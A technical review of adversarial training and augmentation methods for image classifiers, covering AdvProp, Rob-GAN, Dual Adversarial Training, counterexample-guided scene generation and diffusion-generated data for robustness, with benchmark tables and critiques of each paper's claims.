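Blaas and colleagues conjecture that Adversarial AutoAugment works because its policy network solves the adversarial problem badly, leaving a lot of randomness and only a mild preference for hard images. They also tried schedules that mixed hard and easy augmentations. The best one, which returned to easy augmentations at the end of training, slightly beat random augmentation on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. They didn't repeat the ImageNet comparison, where the learned policies had beaten random ones by a full point. Still, their explanation fits both the collapse to upside-down people in pose estimation and the damage from the hardest rotations and shifts of brain scans.

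### AdvProp: small perturbations for ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, found a way to raise it with the same kind of bounded examples. They attributed the usual drop to batch normalisation, a step inside many image networks that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so a single set of statistics shared by both fits neither.

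Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares everything else. For each clean batch, the program makes an adversarial copy with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. The clean batch goes through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones, and the program minimises the sum of the two losses. After training, it drops the auxiliary layers.

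The table compares ordinary training, training on both kinds of image with shared normalisation, and AdvProp. EfficientNet-B7 was the largest standard model in a leading family of image classifiers at the time. ImageNet-C contains photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions, while Stylized-ImageNet replaces each photograph's texture with that of a painting. The ImageNet-C score measures error, so lower is better, and the other figures are accuracies in percent.

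| Network and test set | Ordinary | Shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet-C (error) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet-A | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7, Stylized-ImageNet | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

Without the separation, ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B7 still gained accuracy, and the separation added only 0.1 points on ordinary photographs. It helped more on the unfamiliar sets, accounting for nearly half of the improvement on ImageNet-C and more than half on ImageNet-A. Xie and colleagues think larger networks are better at handling both kinds of image with the same layers. As evidence, they ran clean images through the auxiliary layers, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for the smallest EfficientNet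 and by 1.9 for B7.

Small networks also did better with weaker attacks. The smallest EfficientNet reached 77.6% when each pixel could change by 1 and 77.1% when it could change by 4. Its gain on ImageNet-A was only 0.4 points, compared with 7.0 for B7, so the largest reported improvements depend on having a large network. Xie and colleagues didn't report accuracy under attack, so AdvProp should not be treated as a defence.

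Later work supports the benefit more than the explanation. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) found in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* that separate batch statistics aren't necessary, and that a small number of separate parameters for each kind of input is enough. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network, they used different versions of a single input vector for clean and adversarial images and shared all the other parameters. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose by 1.12 percentage points to 83.76%.

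*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that earlier work found that adding clean images to adversarial training can also greatly reduce robustness, and that normalising clean and adversarial images separately prevents most of this loss.

The main drawback is that five attack steps and a second training batch make each pass through the data take about seven times as much computation as usual. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that simply cutting the number of passes to match the computation of ordinary training severely reduced accuracy, and proposes a way of making and using the adversarial images that takes less computation.

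### Keeping only the scenes a detector gets wrong

A program that builds its own scenes can make large changes to them and still label them correctly. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) used such a program to improve a car detector. The program pastes up to three cars from a library of 36 onto one of 35 road backgrounds, then adjusts the brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Fourteen numbers describe each scene, and the position of each car is known because the program put it there.

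The method needs no gradients. It samples a scene, runs the detector and keeps the image only if precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a real car) or recall (the share of real cars that the detector finds) is below 75%. It also records the properties of every failure in an "error table". Of 500 failures analyzed, 13 had the same combination of a white car seen from behind, a forest road and the other cars facing the camera.

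The detector was trained on 1,500 random scenes and had about 98% precision and recall on ordinary test scenes. On a test set of only failures, its precision was 64.1% and its recall 76.3%. Cropping, flipping and blurring half of the training images raised these to 69.9% and 81.4%. Adding 750 failures, sampled to cover the possible scenes evenly, raised them to 79.8% and 88.3%.

This comparison favours the new method, because the failures it added were new scenes, while the standard augmentation only altered old ones. Dreossi and colleagues didn't run the obvious control of adding 750 new random scenes whether or not the detector fails on them. The failures used for testing came from the same renderer and were failures of the original detector, so the gain on real roads could be much smaller.

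Sampling from the situations in the error table found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling, and 250 of the 329 improved the detector about as much as 750 failures found by random sampling. Failures became harder to find as the detector improved. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. Accuracy on ordinary scenes stayed at 98% or higher throughout.

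### Which gains have held

Researchers now usually test this kind of method by training on one style of image and testing on others. The PACS dataset has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and OfficeHome has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare many methods on both datasets in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of some of these methods.

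| Method | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8 | 43.6 |
| Volpi and colleagues | 61.1 | 44.8 |
| RandConv | 62.7 | 44.1 |
| AdvST | 67.1 | 52.6 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 69.5 | 54.4 |

Volpi and colleagues' method still beats ordinary training, but only slightly. RandConv does about as well without an adversary, by filtering each image with random weights to scramble its colours and textures. AdvST brings larger gains. It also searches for changes that raise the loss, but it adjusts the settings of standard image transformations instead of individual pixels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues search over transformation settings too, and keep a penalty on feature distance much like the one Volpi and colleagues used in 2018. They add a rule that lowers the learning rate when training becomes more sensitive to small changes in the parameters.

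The original gains on digits look very small next to later results. Four rounds of Volpi and colleagues' method raised average accuracy over the four test sets from 50.7% to 53.2%. In the results collected by *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024), ordinary training reaches 52.0% and RandConv 74.6%. Adversarial methods have improved too, and one called CADA reaches 80.6%, close to the best result of 82.6%.

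Random augmentation remains a strong competitor to worst-case search. *PEER pressure* (2025) reports that random augmentation beat more complex strategies designed for this problem. Its method varies the strength and number of random transformations during training and averages the classifier's parameters over time, because training a single model on such varied images can distort its features. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) also tries to improve random augmentation, by stopping the classifier from forgetting earlier transformations. Any claim that worst-case search helps therefore needs a comparison with well-tuned random augmentation, which the 2018 experiments on digits and street scenes lacked.

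A more basic objection is that nobody knows which unfamiliar images will turn up. Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, compare existing methods to a lottery, in which a classifier does well only if the new images happen to resemble the augmented ones. The losses on USPS and on some of the city scenes fit this description. Their method creates several artificial styles from fixed groups of ordinary transformations, then trains a second network to recognise the style of a batch and adjust the classifier to it. It uses a worst-case search only for small perturbations, as an extra term in the training loss.

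Altering real images also limits how far the search can go. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that these methods can't cover arbitrary styles very different from the training data. *PAPT++* (September 2026) uses a diffusion model to search further. It works in rounds, like Deliberate Practice, but it uses the classifier to guide the diffusion model toward images with a high loss and adds them to real training data.

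## Training one network against both a generator and an attacker

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019) trains a single network against a generator and an attacker in the same run. The generator supplies new images, a PGD attacker perturbs real ones, and the network trains on both. The network is both the discriminator and the classifier that the attacker targets, so it outputs the probability that an image is real and a probability for each class.

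### How Rob-GAN works

Training has two stages. In the first, each update of the shared network starts with a batch of real images. PGD changes them within a small bound to raise the network's loss. The generator makes another batch from noise and requested labels, which the attacker leaves alone. If x′ is a perturbed real image with label y, and x_g an image generated for label y_g, the network's update raises the average of

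$$\log D(x') + \log f(y \mid x') + \log\left(1 - D(x_g)\right)$$

The middle term rewards the network for classifying the perturbed real images correctly. The generator's update then raises the average of

$$\log f(y_g \mid x_g) - \log\left(1 - D(x_g)\right)$$

The first term here has the opposite sign to the one in the three-player GAN. Rob-GAN rewards its generator for images that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence, so only the attacker searches for hard examples.

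The design comes from the auxiliary classifier GAN, except that Liu and Hsieh dropped the loss term that trains the shared network to classify generated images. They did so because a poor generator produces unrecognisable images, and learning to label them gives the network misleading gradients.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the network no longer trains to tell real images from generated ones. It trains only to classify perturbed images of both kinds. In the code released with *Rob-GAN*, the suggested weight for generated images is 0.3 to 0.8 relative to real ones. The example settings use five PGD steps per attack and five updates of the shared network for each generator update.

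### Robust around training images, fragile around test images

Liu and Hsieh argue for adding a generator by pointing to a weakness of adversarial training. They trained VGG16, a standard image network, on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and tracked the length of the loss gradient, ‖∇ₓL‖₂. When this is small, a small change to the image hardly affects the loss. The gradient length settled at a low level on training images but kept rising on test images throughout training. The gap between training and test accuracy also widened as the attack grew stronger, until the attack was strong enough to ruin both accuracies.

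Adversarial training had made the network robust around the images it trained on, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images. A generator that matched the real distribution exactly would supply unlimited new images, and adversarial training could then make the network robust around those too.

A real generator falls short of this. It learns from the same training images as the classifier, so it can help only by filling the gaps between them plausibly. Rewarding it for images that are classified confidently also favours typical images over varied ones. Zhong, Liu and Hsieh (2020) found in *Improving the Speed and Quality of GAN by Adversarial Training* that the images generated for a CIFAR-100 class with Rob-GAN's loss collapsed towards one another.

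### Accuracy under attack

The table compares Rob-GAN with adversarial training of the same network without a generator. The ImageNet subset has 143 classes, with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Accuracies are in percent.

| Attack bound, scale −1 to 1 | Same bound, scale 0 to 255 | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| 0 | 0 | 81.45 | 81.1 |
| 0.02 | 2.6 | 69.15 | 70.41 |
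| 0.04 | 5.1 | 53.74 | 57.43 |
| 0.08 | 10.2 | 23.58 | 30.25 |
| **ImageNet subset** | | | |
| 0 | 0 | 20.05 | 32.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| 0.02 | 2.6 | 12.52 | 19.1 |
| 0.03 | 3.8 | 8.32 | 13.7 |

Liu and Hsieh rescaled pixels to the range −1 to 1, matching the generator's output. Each bound is therefore equivalent to one half as large on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their main result is a rise in accuracy from 29.6% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack. An earlier version, Liu and Hsieh (2018), *From Adversarial Training to Generative Adversarial Networks*, gives the corresponding clean accuracies as 81.5% and 81.1%. Judging by the table, the attack's bound was about 0.07, or 9 on the scale from 0 to 255.

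Rob-GAN's improvement differs between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is almost the same with and without the generator, and Rob-GAN's lead grows as the attack gets stronger, which indicates better robustness. On the ImageNet subset, the lead is largest with no attack, and both networks keep about 42% of their clean accuracy under the strongest attack. There, Rob-GAN seems to have produced a better classifier overall, compared with a very weak baseline, without reducing the share of accuracy lost to the attack.

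Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD and expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results. A stronger attack could change the gap between the two columns. They also didn't compare Rob-GAN with adversarial training on images from a separately trained GAN. They found that fine-tuning improved accuracy considerably, so some or all of the gain might come from the extra images rather than from training the generator and the classifier together. Later researchers used the simpler method of training on extra images, with separate diffusion models and far more images.

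### Does a robust discriminator train a better generator?

Liu and Hsieh also argue that a robust discriminator should force the generator to make larger, more meaningful changes. If small, meaningless patterns can fool the discriminator, the generator can raise its score by adding them, much as an attacker would. When the discriminator learns to reject one pattern, the generator finds another, and the images get no better.

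They support this with a bound. Suppose the discriminator currently rejects a generated image, so that D is about 0, and the generator's next update makes it accept the image, so that D is about 1. Let w be the generator's parameters, L_D the most that D can change per unit of change in the image, and L_G the most that the image can change per unit of change in w. Then

$$1 \approx D(G(z; w_{t+1})) - D(G(z; w_t)) \le L_D\, L_G\, \|w_{t+1} - w_t\|$$

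and therefore

$$\|w_{t+1} - w_t\| \ge \frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

If L_G is 1 and L_D is 100, a move of 0.01 may be enough to fool the discriminator. If L_D is 1 instead, the generator has to move by at least 1. Liu and Hsieh conclude that the generator takes tiny steps and converges slowly when the discriminator is fragile.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the bound. The inequality gives the shortest move that could fool the discriminator, and the generator may well move farther. It also doesn't specify a direction, so a long move could take the images away from the real ones. By itself, the inequality shows only that a robust discriminator is harder to fool, which could just as easily slow the generator down. The bound also doesn't match the method, because it depends on how steeply D changes around generated images, while Rob-GAN's attacker perturbs real ones. In 2018 Liu and Hsieh left a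 rigorous analysis to future work, and two years later they and Zhong wrote that nobody had satisfactorily explained why adversarial training helps GANs.

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019) proved in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled* that a robust discriminator gives the generator a smooth objective. If moving every generated image by less than *r* changes the discriminator's output by less than *a* on average, then moving the images that far changes the generator's objective by less than a constant times *a*.

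Their toy example shows why that matters. All the real data sits at 0, the generator puts all its output at a single point θ, and the discriminator is D(x) = ψx. With no limit on ψ, the best discriminator separates the two points equally well whether θ is 5 or 0.001. The objective is flat everywhere except at 0, so the generator has no slope to follow. Robustness limits the size of ψ to a/r. With the simplest of the losses they consider, the objective becomes

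$$\max_{|\psi| \le a/r} \psi\theta = \frac{a}{r}\,|\theta|$$

which slopes towards the right answer from both sides. The theorem still doesn't prove that training gets there, or gets there faster.

Zhou and Krähenbühl penalised the discriminator for changing its output when a one-step attack altered a generated image. On CIFAR-10 with the original GAN loss, this lowered FID from 34.25 to 24.06, while an existing penalty on the discriminator's gradient lowered it only to 30.22. With the Wasserstein loss, which is also common, the gradient penalty did better, giving 26.20 compared with 28.42 for the attack-based penalty. A stronger version of the attack-based penalty, which keeps the discriminator's internal features stable under attack, gave 24.90.

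### How much faster?

Liu and Hsieh report that adding the attacker made GAN training converge 3 to 7 times faster. They plotted the Inception Score against epochs, or passes through the data. One comparison was with SN-GAN, a leading GAN of the time that limits the discriminator's steepness in a different way. On the ImageNet subset, Rob-GAN overtook SN-GAN within 25 epochs for 64-pixel images and within 50 for 128-pixel images.

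Counting epochs leaves out the cost of the attack. Zhong and colleagues timed both methods and found that each training iteration took Rob-GAN 2.0 times as long as SN-GAN at 64 pixels and 2.3 times as long at 128, so the saving in hours is smaller than the saving in epochs. They also measured image quality by FID, with mixed results:

| Dataset | SN-GAN | Rob-GAN | FastGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.59 | 20.75 | 12.97 |
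| ImageNet subset, 64 pixels | 29.70 | 14.64 | 12.04 |
| ImageNet subset, 128 pixels | 30.83 | 33.98 | 14.48 |

FastGAN is Zhong and colleagues' successor to Rob-GAN. It reduces the computation needed for the attack by getting the gradients for the image and the network's parameters from the same backward pass. It also changes the loss, partly to make the images within each class more varied.

The new loss seems to matter more than the attack. When Zhong and colleagues switched off adversarial training in FastGAN, FID on CIFAR-10 rose only from 12.97 to 13.93. When they kept the attack but went back to Rob-GAN's loss, it rose to 20.90. On CIFAR-100, the same two changes raised FID from 17.27 to 19.43 and 43.69, respectively. Adversarial training appears to help the generator, but the effect in these tests was modest.

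They also offer a partial explanation. An earlier optimiser for two-player games, Follow-the-Ridge, corrects the discriminator for the generator's latest update, using second derivatives that take a lot of computation. Zhong and colleagues show that a one-step attack adds a similar correction to the discriminator's update. The two corrections match, up to a scaling factor, only if the discriminator's gradient always has length 1, which FastGAN doesn't enforce.

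### Using the attack as the generator

Rob-GAN still has a separate generator network. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use PGD instead of a generator to produce the images that the discriminator learns to reject.

Their method, Dual Adversarial Training, treats a classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to plausible inputs and high energy to implausible ones. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score s_k(x) for each class k. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. That leaves the overall level free to carry a second piece of information, namely how realistic the image is. The energy of an image with label y is −s_y(x), and the network's verdict on whether the image is real is

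$$D(x) = \frac{S(x)}{1 + S(x)}, \qquad S(x) = \sum_k e^{s_k(x)}$$

With two classes, scores of 0 and −5 give the first class a probability of 99.3% and D a value of about 0.5. Scores of −4 and −9 give the same 99.3%, but D falls to about 0.02. One network is again both the discriminator and the target classifier, this time with no separate output for D.

Each training step runs PGD twice. The first run is for ordinary adversarial training of the classifier on real images. The second run starts from an image unrelated to the task, such as a photograph of something outside ImageNet's classes. The program picks a class y′ at random and repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises that class's score:

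$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \frac{\nabla_x s_{y'}(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x s_{y'}(x_t)\|_2}$$

Here η is the step size. There is no limit on how far the image can move. After at most T steps, with T between 15 and 110 depending on the network and dataset, the image becomes a contrastive sample. The network learns to rate contrastive samples as not real and unaltered real images as real, using the same two-class cross-entropy loss as in a GAN.

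Running the second attack again after training generates an image of a chosen class. The starting image serves the same purpose as the GAN's noise vector. Yin and colleagues found that pure noise also works as a starting point, although unrelated photographs give better images. Unlike a GAN's generator, the attack has no parameters of its own. It relies entirely on the classifier's gradients and must be run from scratch for every image.

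The objective resembles a GAN's, but its ideal solution differs. An ideal GAN generator reproduces how often each kind of image occurs. Here, an ideal attack could move every starting image to whichever point scores highest, so the network's best response is to give all real images the same score, D = 1/2, and give nothing else a higher score. In theory, the network learns which images are possible but not how common they are. In practice, the attack's outputs vary because it runs for a limited number of steps and starts from many different images.

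### What makes an attack produce realistic images

The same kind of gradient step can thus produce an adversarial example or a new image, depending on the starting point, the bound and the network. Following the gradient mostly adds noise on an ordinary classifier, but adds recognisable features of the class on an adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had not been trained to distinguish real images from contrastive ones produced ImageNet pictures with an FID of 15.1. Training with the contrastive samples lowered the FID to 6.9.

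The two uses lie on a continuum. Yin and colleagues also started from real images and pushed them towards another class, with larger and larger bounds on the change. With a large bound, the image turned into one of the target class, so a search that began as an adversarial attack had made the original label wrong.

Adversarial training, which limits how steeply any class score can change with the image, also kept the process stable. In a run with ResNet-50, the gradients stayed bounded when the classification half used perturbed images but grew by orders of magnitude when it used ordinary ones. This result supports Liu and Hsieh's intuition about robust discriminators better than their bound does, though it concerns stability, not speed.

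### Robustness and image quality in one network

Yin and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, limiting the square root of the summed squared pixel changes to 0.5 on the CIFAR sets and 3 on ImageNet, so their robust accuracies can't be compared with Rob-GAN's. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network and training | Clean | Robust | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Adversarial training | 92.4 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
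| Dual, T = 40 | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.1 |
| Dual, T = 50 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 7.6 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| Adversarial training | 72.2 | 47.8 | 23.6 |
| Dual, T = 45 | 65.8 | 45.9 | 10.7 |
| **ImageNet, ResNet-50** | | | |
| Adversarial training | 64.9 | 40.0 | 15.1 |
| Dual, T = 15 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
| Dual, T = 30 | 56.0 | 37.1 | 5.3 |
| **ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L** | | | |
| Adversarial training | 78.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
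| Dual, T = 110 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 3.3 |

The best FID is 3.29, about the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a specialised image generator, and better than the 4.59 of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model. A larger version of VAR reaches 1.73. The extra training starts from a classifier that has already gone through adversarial training, so it adds only 5% to 56% to the total compute.

The jump in robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-L, a newer and larger network, is misleading. The starting classifier had been trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately, and in the second stage Yin and colleagues switched to the kind of attack used in the test. In the other rows, where the type of attack didn't change, robust accuracy stayed level or fell.

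With Dual Adversarial Training, clean accuracy fell in every case, and a longer attack during training gave better images but a worse classifier. Learning to generate therefore didn't improve classification, whereas Rob-GAN's generated images seemed to. One likely reason is that Rob-GAN's fine-tuning uses generated images as labelled examples of their classes, while Dual Adversarial Training uses them only as examples of fake images, so its classification half trains only on the original images and their perturbed copies.

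## What generated images add to adversarial training

Rob-GAN's fine-tuning stage attacks labelled generated images along with real ones, and the most robust image classifiers are now trained in much the same way. But their developers train the generator separately, in advance, and don't try to make it produce difficult images. It only has to supply more images for the attacker to make difficult, because robust accuracy takes far more training data than clean accuracy.

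### Why robust accuracy needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple problem. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus random noise, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with a typical size of 1. The noise in each number has standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^{1/4}, so when d is large the noise is much larger than the signal.

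One training example (x, y) is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier takes w = yx as its estimate of θ and labels a new input x′ by the sign of the score w · x′. Each entry of w is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the score sums over all d entries, while the signal adds up to about d in favour of the right label.

An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling. Moving each number in x′ by ε against the sign of the matching number in w shifts the score by ε times the sum of w's absolute values, and absolute values can't cancel. If the classifier averages n examples, the noise in each number of w shrinks to σ/√n, and the attack shifts the score by about 0.8εdσ/√n. This has to stay below d:

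$$0.8\,\frac{\varepsilon d\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

The number of examples needed grows with √d because σ² does. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number proportional to ε²√d is enough, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d.

For example, when d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and every number in θ is 1 or −1, a classifier built from one example gets more than 99.9% of new inputs right, but it gets only about half right under attack. With four examples, it gets more than 99.9% right even under attack. With 100 times as many dimensions, the number of examples needed for accuracy under attack would be about ten times as large.

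The gap depends on the data. In a second problem, every number in the input is +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each number back to +1 or −1 undoes a small attack, so the classifier needs no more data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. MNIST digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or white, so robustness on MNIST is a poor guide to robustness on photographs.

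On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the network's robustness that failed to generalise.

Longer training can lower robust accuracy on test images, even as the training loss keeps dropping and clean accuracy stays stable. This is called robust overfitting. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work in which stopping training early helped about as much as TRADES, a popular loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. They also report that augmentation beyond flips and crops had not helped adversarial training, and suggest that altered copies stay too close to the originals. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021)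 made such augmentation helpful by also averaging the classifier's parameters over the course of training.

Extra real images help much more. In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection and 57.14% without them. The collection's owners had already withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, which gave researchers another reason to try generated ones.

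### The standard recipe

Gowal and colleagues work in three steps. They first train a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier f₀ on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then generate a large set of images and label each one with f₀'s prediction, known as a pseudo-label. Finally, they run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, f_0(x))\right]$$

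Here α sets the weight of the real images, and δ stays within the usual bound. The generator produces all its images before the robust classifier is trained, so the classifier's weaknesses don't influence them.

Gowal and colleagues also give conditions under which this works as well as training on the real distribution. The classifier f₀ has to label every realistic image correctly, and the generated images have to follow the real distribution. For a network of unlimited capacity, a looser second condition is enough. The generator must have some chance of producing any realistic image, and it must not produce unrealistic images that are adversarial examples against f₀.

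Suppose the generator makes an image within ε of a real image of a cat, and f₀ labels the generated image "dog". Adversarial training then pushes the robust classifier to label everything within ε of the generated image "dog", including the real cat image. A generator rewarded for fooling a classifier could produce such images, so it would be a risky source of training images for this method.

Even unrealistic generated images can improve robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million very blurry images from these distributions. Adding these images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real, and they helped at every proportion of real images from 50% to 90%. With fewer real images, robust accuracy fell. Better generators brought much larger gains. Of the four generators they studied, a diffusion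 model came closest to the real distribution and produced the best results.

### Measuring how close generated images are to real ones

Earlier in 2021, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, had asked when robustness learned on generated images carries over to real ones. They measured a classifier's robustness R as the average distance from an example to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. If both sets have the same mix of classes, then

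$$|R_{\text{generated}} - R_{\text{real}}| \le W$$

where W is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images of the same class, averaged over the classes.

If a generated cat is matched with a real cat at distance t, the nearest mislabelled input to one is at most t farther from the other. Averaging over the matching with the smallest average distance gives the bound. The bound guarantees some robustness on real images only when W is smaller than the classifier's robustness on generated images, which is itself a small distance.

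W is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues estimated closeness with a discriminator. An ordinary discriminator is no use for this, because even a four-layer network could tell the images of every generator they tried from real ones almost perfectly. They therefore trained discriminators on attacked images and recorded how accuracy A(ε) fell as the attack's bound grew. Their measure, ARC, is the area between this curve and chance:

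$$\text{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \left(A(\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d\varepsilon$$

If all real images sat at one point and all generated images at another, a distance t away, accuracy would stay at 100% until ε reached t/2. ARC would then be t/4, and W would be t. Sehwag and colleagues proved that, in general, W is at least four times ARC. This bounds W only from below, so a small ARC doesn't guarantee a small W. In their experiments, though, ARC correctly ranked the generators by how much robustness carried over to real images, and FID did not. Diffusion models did better than GANs.

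They also used a robust discriminator to score individual images and kept those it was least able to distinguish from real ones, which gave better results than a random selection. The discriminator thus selects realistic images, and only the adversarial attack makes them difficult.

### From 57% to 74%

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack and sometimes with stronger attacks. The table gives its CIFAR-10 figures in percent, with ε = 8 on a 0–255 scale. WRN-70-16 is a Wide-ResNet with 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width. The classifiers in the last two rows come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

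| Work | Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| Best without extra data, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | ResNeSt-152 | 10 million | 87.3 | 62.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |

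Across the three rows that use the same network, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% to 66.1% and then to 70.7%, and clean accuracy rose by eight points in all. Some of these gains came from better training methods rather than the generated images. The number of images isn't the only factor either, since Wang and colleagues beat Gowal and colleagues with half as many images, using a newer diffusion model.

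Using more generated images does help when the generator stays the same. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* lists results for Wang and colleagues' method, in which a smaller network reached 63.4% with a million images and 67.3% with 20 million. The run with 20 million images was also six times as long, but doubling the length of the million-image run added only 0.6 points, so most of the gain probably came from the extra images.

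### How far can this go?

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network and on the number and quality of the generated images. Their networks had 6 to 316 million parameters, and their training sets had 5 to 100 million images. They varied quality by using different generators and numbers of sampling steps. The images closest to real ones, with an FID of 1.65, came from the discriminator guidance of Kim, Kim and colleagues, which pulls samples towards realism. They fitted the test loss with a formula that simplifies to

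$$L = \frac{A}{N^{r}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{b}}{D^{s}} + E\,(1+F)^{a}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images and F their FID. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become. It comes to 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and to 0.48 for perfect ones.

The fit indicated that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its dataset. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.6% by training on more images. Training with more compute gave the 73.7% in the table. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy. That is far better than Deliberate Practice achieved on ImageNet without real training images, but here the generators had learned from the CIFAR-10 photographs.

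The same fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the projection extends the fit by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes the same kind of network and training. The projection is decent evidence that scaling up the current approach won't solve the problem, but the exact figures are uncertain.

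To find out what causes the plateau, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the attack had probably destroyed the evidence for the original label. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

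An attack with ε = 8 can therefore change what a small photograph shows, at least when the target is a robust network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is 96.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training also create invalid images, which would mean that adversarial training also uses some wrong labels. The attack didn't cause every human error, since the three people mislabelled, on average, more than a tenth of the same images before the attack.

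### Is 73.7% still the record?

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a step before each activation function in Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. If a feature's value is close to its average over the training set, the step replaces it with that average. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit.

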